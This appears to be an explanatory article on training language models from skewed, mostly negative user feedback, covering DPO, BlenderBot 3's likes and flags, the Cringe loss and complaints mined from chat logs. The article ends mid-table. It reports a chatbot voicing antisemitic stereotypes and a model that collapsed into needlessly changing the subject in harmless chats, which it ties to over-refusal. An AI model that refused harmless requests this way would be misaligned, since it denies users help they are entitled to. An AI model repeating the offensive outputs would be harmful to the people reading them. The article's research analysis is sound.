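# Aligning language models when almost all feedback is negative

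## Why feedback can be mostly negative

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. The second stage, alignment training, relies heavily on human judgments of the model's outputs. Some judgments come from paid raters who follow written guidelines. Others come from users after release, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. OpenAI, for example, used this data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 model update, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

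Feedback from users costs little and comes from the people a product is for, but it can be very lopsided. A developer may have thousands of complaints, a handful of compliments and far more answers that nobody rated. Feedback is skewed when one label, here "bad", is far more common than the other. How much a model can learn from skewed feedback depends on how the skew arose and on what the training method can do with a complaint.

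### How a thumbs-down becomes a training signal

A user of a deployed assistant with a thumbs-down button types a prompt, *x*, and the assistant produces an output, *y*. Researchers call the model in training a policy and write it as π(*y*|*x*), a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The probabilities always sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of one output, the total probability of the other outputs must rise.

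A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is binary feedback, which labels a single output as good or bad. Paid raters more often produce preference pairs by marking which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Comparing outputs is easier than scoring them. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

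Developers can use either kind of label to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is as a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). With pairs, they usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one output over another depends on the difference between the outputs' rewards. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the reward model can be a classifier that estimates the chance of a thumbs-up.

The next step is to adjust the policy so that its outputs earn more reward. Pushed too far, this backfires, because a reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, and subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with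 Human Feedback*, set out the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs. The second is the penalty, and β sets its price. For any given reward, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

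The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises with reward. *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, cutting an answer's reward by 2 multiplies its odds relative to any other answer to that prompt by about 0.14.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). In other words, any policy already implies a reward: how much more probable it makes an output than the reference model does, plus a term for the prompt. That term is the obstacle, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible output and nobody can compute it in practice. But two outputs for the same prompt share the same *Z*(*x*), and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. What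 remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred output, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training widens the gap between the two outputs. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term but enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

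A single thumbs-down doesn't fit the DPO loss because it supplies *y_l* but no *y_w*. Using a liked answer from another prompt as *y_w* doesn't help, because *Z*(*x*) differs between prompts and no longer cancels. A thumbs-down is also an absolute judgment that the answer was bad, while the DPO loss depends only on differences within a prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the zero point of a reward learned from pairs is arbitrary. Any method that learns from individual ratings has to fix that zero point some other way.

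### Where the skew comes from

Sometimes feedback is mostly negative because most of the outputs are bad. This is clearest when a program does the labelling, since it scores every attempt and nobody chooses which ones to report. Zeng and colleagues describe training of this kind for mathematics and coding. In one scheme, a fully correct answer earns 2 points, a mismatched one loses 1.5 and a missing one loses 2. If 93% of the attempts fail, that is the policy's actual failure rate on those problems. Developers can also produce mostly negative data on purpose. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training models that play chat characters, describes targeting the model's weaknesses by selecting user prompts on which its responses had low or widely varying reward scores. Outputs selected this way are worse than the product's average.

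People may also report bad outputs more readily than good ones. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. The developers used the thumb buttons on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, but they typed something negative about the preceding answer in roughly 7% of turns and something positive in 1%. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have to point out a fault to get a better answer, but gain nothing by praising a good one. The 7-to-1 ratio is not clean evidence of lopsided reporting, since some of those answers were presumably bad. However, most turns were neutral in tone, and it is unlikely that all of those followed mediocre answers.

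Some complaints come from satisfied users. In two product surveys analyzed in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), many people who gave high ratings also left a negative comment, probably because they hoped someone would fix the problem. Users also stay silent for many reasons. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), 35% of the ChatGPT users who explained why they had given no feedback were unaware of the option, and 27% lacked the time or interest.

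Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of seeing a label depends on the quality the label is supposed to measure. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where user ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The higher figure is a statistical estimate from an earlier publication on the same method, so it is better read as an indication of how large the gap can be than as a measurement. The bias may also make ratings too positive. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), which studies a live customer-service chat, starts from the hypothesis that the most dissatisfied customers leave without filling in the survey.

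The third source of skew is how feedback is collected. Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app, but it doesn't require a way to give positive feedback. A developer who builds only what the policy requires will collect flag-only feedback, in which users can report bad outputs and all other outputs are unlabeled, so every label is negative however good the app is.

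Ordinary feedback forms are also skewed toward negative feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32. The tools almost always requested negative feedback, but requested positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on mobile. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, some of those who had to report a serious problem ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and searched the menus for a separate reporting option. If a company logs such reports separately, the log with its most serious complaints may therefore contain no positive feedback.

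Feedback channels can also exclude complaints. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. They labelled every other message 0, so about 99.9% of their raw data were "negative" although nobody had complained. To make the classifier workable, they raised the share of loved messages in the training set to 10%.

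A lack of feedback does not show whether a user liked an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as the product of two hidden facts, that the user liked the answer and that the user acted on it. If either is false, nothing is logged. The same holds for flags, which require the user to dislike the answer and act on it. An answer without a flag may be good, or it may be bad and the user did not bother to flag it. The tendency to act also varies with the task, since people often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

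### Ten thousand answers

Lopsided reporting can make feedback mostly negative even when most answers are good. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 are good. Users flag 5% of the bad answers and praise 0.1% of the good ones, and they never flag a good answer or praise a bad one.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 8 | 0 | 7,992 | 8,000 |
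| Bad answers | 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| All answers | 8 | 100 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The developer sees 108 labels, and 100 of them (93%) are negative, even though 80% of the answers are good. About 19% of the unlabelled answers are bad, close to the 20% for all answers. A developer who treats every unlabelled answer as good will therefore mislabel 1,900 answers. One who makes pairs for DPO by matching each flagged answer with an unflagged answer to the same prompt will, at that rate, mark a bad answer as preferred about one time in five.

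This can't be detected from the labels alone. Suppose instead that 8,000 of the answers are bad, and that users flag 1.25% of the bad ones and praise 0.4% of the good ones. They would again give 100 flags and 8 likes. Distinguishing a poor assistant from a good one whose satisfied users rarely respond requires outside knowledge, such as an estimate of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, Bayesian estimates made without such knowledge missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points.

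### How much a rare label is worth

The hundred flags are not necessarily less useful than the eight likes, even though they carry less information when it is measured by surprise. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. A label drawn at random from the 108 is a thumbs-down with probability 100/108, which gives about 0.11 bits, and a thumbs-up with probability 8/108, which gives about 3.75 bits. The eight likes therefore carry about 30 bits in total, and the hundred flags about 11.

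These figures are correct, but they measure how hard it is to guess which button a user pressed, given that the user pressed one. The developer needs to know whether the answer was good. Before any feedback arrives, a given answer has a 20% chance of being bad. A flag raises that to 100%, a gain of 2.3 bits about the answer's quality. A like raises the chance that the answer is good from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.3 bits. This measure reverses the order, so the more common label, the flag, is also the more informative one. The two measures agree when a checker labels every output, because the mix of labels then matches the mix of outputs. If 93% of attempts are wrong, a "correct" label is both rare in the log and informative about the attempt.

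Neither number measures how useful a label is for training. The hundredth complaint about a familiar fault adds little, while the first complaint about a new fault may add a lot, although both count for 0.11 bits. A like also identifies an output worth making more probable, whereas a flag rules out one of an enormous number of possible outputs and leaves the replacement open. But because there are only eight likes, one mistaken click would corrupt an eighth of the developer's evidence about good answers.

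Real users' complaints reflect something that matters to them. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down feedback on a user's first day with Meta AI was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 7% lower. When the share of thumbs-up feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, but they give little reason to dismiss complaints as noise.

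### The classifier that always answers "bad"

Suppose the developer trains a reward model on the 108 labels and measures its accuracy. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "bad" would score 93%, because 100 of the labels are flags. It would be right on only 20% of all 10,000 answers, but the developer doesn't have the labels to discover this. A fairer test on the same data averages the classifier's accuracy on flags (100%) and on likes (0%), which gives 50%, the same as random guessing.

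This classifier is useless as a training signal because it assigns every answer the same reward. The exponential factor in the solution above is then the same for every output and cancels with the same factor in *Z*(*x*), so the best policy is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Training with this reward model could take a great deal of computing power and, at best, reproduce the assistant that drew the complaints.

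Skewed labels push a real classifier toward this extreme, though it will seldom reach it. One remedy is reweighting, which multiplies some examples' effect on training to offset their rarity or the way developers collected them. The extra copies of loved messages in Han and colleagues' training set had much the same effect. If each like counted 12.5 times as much as a flag, the two classes here would balance and the always-"bad" classifier would lose its advantage. But the developer would still have only eight examples of good answers and would learn nothing new about the 9,892 answers that nobody rated.

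### Where the probability goes

The alternative is to skip the classifier and lower the probability of flagged outputs directly, which makes other outputs more likely. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case in which this shift causes trouble even with a preference pair. The reference model produces answers A and B half the time each and never produces C. A single pair marks A as better than B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the probability of B falls to zero, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. A policy that almost always outputs C, which nobody has rated, therefore minimizes the loss. The full objective rules this out because its KL penalty is infinite for a policy that produces something the reference model never does.

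If the preferred answer is also removed, the labels give no reason to prefer A to C. This is negative-only training, in which the only labelled examples are outputs marked bad. It can end in collapse, where the model produces gibberish, repetition or one stock reply. An anchor is anything that keeps the policy near sensible outputs while training pushes bad ones down, and the KL penalty is the standard example. This kind of anchor preserves both the good and bad habits of the reference model. If training lowers the reward of one flagged answer and leaves the others equal, the lost probability is shared among the others in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. In the example, about one in five of the answers that drew no complaint was bad, so some of that probability goes to bad answers. Any attempt to learn from skewed feedback therefore needs a way to prevent collapse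 and a source of information about which outputs are good.

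## BlenderBot 3: likes and flags on a public chatbot

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States to talk to. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could search the internet and keep notes on what a user had told it. It was much weaker than current models, but Meta later released more than 353,000 of the conversations, with about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Meta's researchers also described in detail how they used such data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

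BlenderBot 3 received roughly as many likes as dislikes. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 2.76 million messages that the bot sent between August 5 and November 17, 2022. Users liked 2.26% of them, disliked about 2.2% and did not react to the rest. The paper's figures for likes vary slightly, but dislikes make up between 46% and 52% of the reactions whichever figure is used. The case is relevant here because the flags were sparse and noisy, and because the researchers tried several ways of training the model to avoid bad outputs, one of which badly damaged it.

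### The deployment

Each of the bot's messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*): off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or ads, and other. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked users to say in their own words what it could have done better.

A safety classifier and a keyword list checked each reply before the user saw it. If either found a problem, the bot changed the subject. The unsafe messages in the released data are therefore mostly ones these checks missed.

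Within days of the launch, Fortune (2022) reported that the bot had displayed antisemitic stereotypes and repeated election-denial claims. Yet users had flagged only 0.11% of the first 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic, according to an update to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). In November, users were still flagging about 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, although paid raters judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate. A developer who relied on flags to count inappropriate messages would have underestimated their number about tenfold.

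The mix of feedback also depended on who was visiting. Before the launch, Meta attracted a small group of users with advertisements, and they liked 4.0% of the large model's messages and disliked 3.0%. Xu and colleagues recall that these early visitors were much less hostile than the people who came after the news coverage, many of whom wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta itself. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of conversations. Users liked 1.5% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations and 2.6% in the others. Some of that gap reflects worse replies, since raters judged 77% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 86% in the others.

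### How accurate the flags were

To check the reactions, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge samples of the same messages. Three crowdworkers rated each message as good or bad, and the majority decided.

| User's reaction | Bot messages | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
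| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers preferred liked messages to unrated ones and unrated ones to disliked ones, so the reactions carry information. But crowdworkers judged liked messages good only 7 percentage points more often than unrated ones. The gap between unrated and disliked messages was much larger, so dislikes were more informative than likes. Even so, they judged about 49% of disliked messages good, with the four kinds of dislike combined in proportion to their numbers.

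Base rates largely explain this. If the samples are representative, the table implies that users disliked about 5.8% of the bad messages and 1.2% of the good ones. A bad message was nearly five times as likely to be disliked, but there were about four and a half times as many good messages, so the two groups received about equal numbers of dislikes. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, users never flagged a good answer, whereas here they flagged a small share of good messages, which was enough to make half the flags doubtful. The table also implies that about 93% of the bad messages drew no reaction.

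A user knows what they meant by a question and may recognize a false statement that a crowdworker, judging the conversation from outside, would accept. Disagreement between the two therefore doesn't show that half of the dislikes were mistakes. Xu and colleagues read the high rates of disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to assess conversation.

The result also depends on how the raters' votes are combined. In an earlier check on a smaller version of the bot, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under that rule, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. The rule makes a message more likely to be counted as disliked than a majority vote would. If each crowdworker independently had a 10% chance of disliking a good message, at least one of the three would dislike it 27% of the time, while a majority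 would dislike it about 3% of the time.

### Finding the trolls

Some users gave wrong feedback on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call them trolls and honest users helpers. A single odd label is weak evidence of trolling, because anyone can misclick. But trolls tend to repeat themselves, so a user's whole record says more than any one label. This is the idea behind user-based denoising, which works in three steps:

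1. Split the labelled messages into several parts. Train a classifier on all the parts except one, and have it predict the labels in the part it has not seen. Repeat this until every label has a prediction to compare with.
2. For each user, calculate how often their labels disagree with the predictions.
3. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, discard everything that user labelled.

Ju and colleagues tested this and several variants on a small artificial benchmark in which a classifier learned to recognize unsafe messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten per user. When every user was a helper, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it rose to 31%. Discarding individual suspicious labels reduced it to 19%. Discarding all the labels from suspicious users reduced it only to 23%, because even a troll gives some correct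 labels. The best method discarded the worst users entirely and then removed suspicious labels from the rest, which reduced the error rate to 12%. Knowing exactly who the trolls were would have reduced it to 8%.

Despite these gains, only 54% of the examples that the best method removed should have been removed. That may be acceptable when labels are plentiful, but it would hurt a developer who has only eight likes.

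None of the methods helped against users who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe. The error rate was 21% with ordinary training and 28% with the method that had otherwise worked best. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so its predictions could not be used to identify the trolls. Flag-only feedback should cause a similar failure, because a classifier trained on it always predicts "bad", which matches every troll's flags. Ju and colleagues mention treating unrated messages as positive, or ignoring them, but tested neither.

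### What the reactions taught a reward model

Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to tell good messages from bad, and tested them on messages that all three crowdworkers agreed on. A reward model trained on users' reactions was right 80.7% of the time, and user-based denoising raised this to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%, and adding the denoised reactions raised that to 89.2%.

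A reward model trained only on users' reactions, about 79,000 of them, reached 80.7% on validation data, while one trained on just 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5%. Adding the reactions to that small set of labels raised the figure to 83.8%, but adding them to the full set of about 19,000 crowdworker labels improved that set's result by only 0.1 points. For training the reward model, user feedback was therefore mainly useful as a substitute for paid labels.

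This comparison is biased toward models that predict crowdworkers' judgments, though, because crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for the test. A reward model that predicted users' opinions perfectly would lose points wherever users and crowdworkers disagree. The test may therefore understate what the model learned about users from their reactions.

### From unlikelihood training to the Cringe loss

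The next problem was how to train the chatbot itself on a bad message. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in a human text.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that does the opposite for an unwanted token *c*:

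$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UL}}=-\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

The loss is about 2.3 when the token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it has a probability of 0.1. The push on the token's score also weakens as the token becomes less probable, so training doesn't keep lowering the score indefinitely. Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. In the basic method, they penalized tokens that had already appeared, while ordinary training raised the probability of the correct next token in the same position, so probability taken from a repeated token could go to the correct one.

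A disliked message doesn't come with the correct next token. Training with the unlikelihood term alone raises the scores of all tokens other than the disliked one, especially those to which the model already assigns high probability.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, filled this gap by letting the model suggest a replacement. (The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation".) For each token in a bad message, the method does the following:

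1. Give the model the text up to that point and compute its scores for the next token.
2. Take the highest-scoring tokens, five in these experiments, leaving out the one that appears in the bad message.
3. Draw one of them at random, with likelier tokens having a higher chance. This is the substitute.
4. Adjust the model so that the substitute's score, *s*⁺, rises relative to the bad token's score, *s*⁻, using the loss

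$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cringe}}=\log\big(1+\exp(s^{-}-s^{+})\big)$$

Suppose the bad token scores 4 and the substitute 3. The loss is then about 1.31, and training raises the substitute's score relative to the bad token's. Once the substitute leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient is about a sixth as large. The formula has the same shape as the DPO loss, but it compares single tokens, and the preferred token is the model's own guess. Adolphs and colleagues train on good messages in the usual way and add a weighted Cringe loss on bad ones.

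The model's own predictions thus keep the probability among tokens that were already likely. This works only if those tokens are acceptable, and Adolphs and colleagues state that they assume the model is already good enough to offer reasonable candidates. The method also penalizes every token in a bad message, including the harmless ones. If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, only "Sydney" is wrong, but training also lowers the probability of "capital".

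In one experiment, Adolphs and colleagues trained a chatbot to respond safely to toxic comments. Before training, 59.4% of its replies were safe. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7% and the Cringe loss to 94.5%. They then had the model write new replies, labelled them with a classifier and trained again on the enlarged data, which raised the share to 99.9%. A different toxicity detector also gave 99.9%, which makes the result more credible because the classifier that labelled the new replies was also used to grade the results.

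The advantage was much smaller on ordinary conversations that people had rated good or bad. F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's reply and a good human one, rose from 14.9 to 17.5 with unlikelihood training and to 17.8 with the Cringe loss. A follow-up, *Some things are more Cringe than others* (2023), adapted the loss to preference pairs and found that this beat the binary-feedback version at both reducing repetition and following instructions. That fits the idea that a real preferred answer is more useful than a guessed one.

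### What the dislikes added

Xu and colleagues tried several ways of using the BlenderBot 3 data with a 3-billion-parameter version of the model. They used the Cringe loss for bad messages and ordinary training for the rest. They measured the share of new replies that their reward model classified as good, and the replies' F1 overlap with replies from experts in their lab.

| Training data | Replies the reward model called good | F1 |
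|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All the bot's messages, good or bad, as examples to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Users' likes and dislikes | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user feedback | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Labels from the main reward model, good messages only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Labels from the main reward model, good and bad messages | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

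Xu and colleagues give 94.5% for the last row in their table but 90.4% in their prose. The table is more likely to be right, because 90.4% is also the figure for a single round and so is probably a copying error.

Training directly on the users' reactions raised the first measure by less than 2 points and lowered F1. But when the researchers trained a reward model on those same reactions and had it label all the deployment messages, the first measure rose to 89.5%. This step used no new human judgments about the bot. The reward model extended the labels from about 4% of the messages to all of them, and it probably averaged out some of the noise. So the reactions contained a good deal of usable information that direct training had failed to capture.

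Whether the bad messages helped depends on the measure. As measured by the reward model, they added a negligible 0.1 points. F1 rose by 0.12 over the original model with good messages alone and by 0.96 with good and bad messages together, so the bad messages account for most of that gain. Neither measure is very reliable. The chatbot was trained on labels from the same reward model that scored it, and F1 gives a low score to a good reply that uses different words from the expert's. The evidence supports a modest benefit from negative examples when they are used alongside plenty of positive ones.

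The researchers then trained the full-sized model for three rounds. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good, and this share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the first, second and third rounds. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, but they cover only 213 conversations, all on safe subjects. During training, the researchers noticed that the reward model was failing to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they added hand-written rules to catch them. Without those rules, further training could have rewarded these faults.

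When users tried the new model on the public site, they liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12% for the old one. Dislikes fell only from 1.63% to 1.40%, even though crowdworkers had found that the share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. The low accuracy of the flags helps explain this. If users dislike 5.8% of bad messages and 1.2% of good ones, as the earlier table implies, an improvement of this size would reduce dislikes only from about 1.9% of messages to 1.5%, and most of the remaining dislikes would be of good messages. A developer who tracked only complaints could easily miss a large improvement. The sample was also small (957 conversations), so the change in dislikes could be due to chance.

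### Unsafe messages and stock replies

Training on good and bad messages did not make the 3-billion-parameter model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model scored messages on many things besides safety, and some of the messages it labelled good may have been unsafe. They therefore added training data aimed only at safety and compared five versions.

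| Added training data | Replies the reward model called good | F1 | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe messages as negatives | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| One stock reply in unsafe contexts | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies in unsafe contexts | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
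| Varied stock replies, and stock replies as negatives in safe contexts | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| The same, and unsafe messages as negatives | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

The researchers first found the bot's unsafe messages with a classifier and used the Cringe loss to make them less likely. This is the closest the study comes to negative-only training. The quality score fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, F1 fell by almost a third, and safety in hostile conversations only returned to about the original model's level. Xu and colleagues read the output and found that the model's messages were often incoherent. They attribute this to the model having too few good examples of what to say when a sensitive subject came up.

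This is plausible given how the Cringe loss works. In a hostile conversation, the model's most likely alternatives to an offensive word may also be offensive, so the substitute can be as bad as the original. The method also draws a separate substitute for each position, so the substitutes may not form a sentence. The model was also training on many good messages from other conversations, but these did not prevent the problem. Apparently, an anchor has to cover the kind of prompt on which training is pushing outputs down.

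In the next version, the researchers kept the conversation that led to each unsafe message but replaced the message with a stock reply that called the subject sensitive and proposed talking about something else. Training on these as positive examples made safety nearly perfect, but it also caused the model to collapse to the stock reply. The model gave this reply in harmless conversations too, which lowered quality to 39.7%.

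Xu and colleagues suggest that the sentence appeared too often in training and had too little connection to what came before it. A fixed reply also has an advantage over ordinary ones. Suppose that in a harmless conversation the model gives the stock reply a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% among a thousand different good replies. The stock reply is then the most probable single message, so a system that looks for the most probable message will choose it. The problem doesn't show up in the safety score, because a needless change of subject counts as safe. Later models have a related fault called over-refusal, in which they decline or evade harmless requests.

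To weaken this effect, the researchers varied the stock replies by inserting a noun phrase from the user's last message into one of several templates. This tied each reply to its context by naming the subject being avoided, and it spread the probability of stock replies over many different sentences. Quality recovered to 87.7% with no loss of safety, but the model still changed the subject too often.

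The model's training examples showed when to use a stock reply but still not when to avoid one, so the researchers put stock replies into safe conversations and labelled them bad. Quality returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies were safe in the most hostile conversations. Negative examples worked here because the model already had many good replies for safe conversations, so lowering the probability of the stock reply could raise the probability of those.

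In the final version, the researchers added the unsafe messages back as negative examples. This step had lowered quality by 19 points without replacements. With the stock replies in place, the drop was 1.6 points, while F1 and safety rose slightly.

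## Complaints in chat logs: LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

In Meta's experiments, unsafe messages made useful negative examples only when the model also had replies to give in their place. A thumbs-down doesn't provide such a reply, but the user's next message sometimes does. Someone who writes "No, I meant the river, not the city" has rejected an answer and described a better one. Chat logs contain many messages like this, and developers can collect them without building a feedback form.

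Much of the research on users' complaints in chat logs uses two public datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors test and compare models. WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs.

### Five ways to react

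Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five types. They counted only explicit signs, so moving on to another question did not count as feedback. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of the 223 left after excluding offensive and non-English conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

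| Type | Invented example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "What I want is a list of *free* museums" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, she was born in 1912" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for something the answer should have included | "And which of these is cheapest?" | 24 |
| Praise or thanks | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |

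The first four types count as negative, which gives 92 negative cases and 9 positive ones. Requests for clarification are the least clearly negative, since a user can be happy with an answer and still want more detail. Without them, the ratio of negative to positive cases is still more than 7 to 1.

Feedback in WildChat is at least as lopsided as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify WildChat's user messages. About 31% retried an earlier request, usually with some hint about what to change, and 1.25% expressed praise. But the "retry" category is broad. One of their examples is a user who received 20 summer camp themes and asked for 20 more creative ones. Jin and colleagues also note that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

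### Extracting the feedback

Nobody can read a million conversations by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues automated the search:

1. Give a language model (Mixtral-8x7B) a whole conversation and a description of the five types.
2. Ask it to copy out each piece of user text that contains feedback and name its type.
3. Discard anything that does not appear in the user's messages or has an invalid type.

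On the hand-labelled conversations, this method extracted 134 pieces of text, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43%). It found about 58% of the real cases (its recall). It named the right type in only 38 cases, although it never confused praise with a complaint. Some of the errors are matters of judgment, since two human annotators also disagreed fairly often about what counted as feedback. The model needed the list of types, because when the researchers asked it to find any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels.

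The method found feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in 485 of the first 1,000 in WildChat. These counts are probably too high because the method has low precision. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, the hand count of 77 in 223, or 35%, is a better guide. Across all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the method extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive. If its precision was the same throughout, roughly 75,000 of them are real feedback.

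A better prompt helped only somewhat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled user messages throughout 109 conversations and gave GPT-4o-mini worked examples of each type of feedback. The model's precision was 61%, but it found only 36% of the feedback.

### Training on the labels alone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained three models to imitate about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 69% of comparisons for Pythia-1.4B, 81.5% for Pythia-2.8B and 77% for Mistral-7B.

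The original models had been trained only to predict text, not to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped. The researchers therefore also trained Mistral-7B on the same number of random conversations. They then further trained the model trained on praise, using KTO, a method that can use good and bad answers to different prompts. For the bad answers, they used a sample of those where users had pointed out an error. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred each version to the original.

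| Training data for Mistral-7B | Eurus-RM | FsfairX-RM | GPT-4 |
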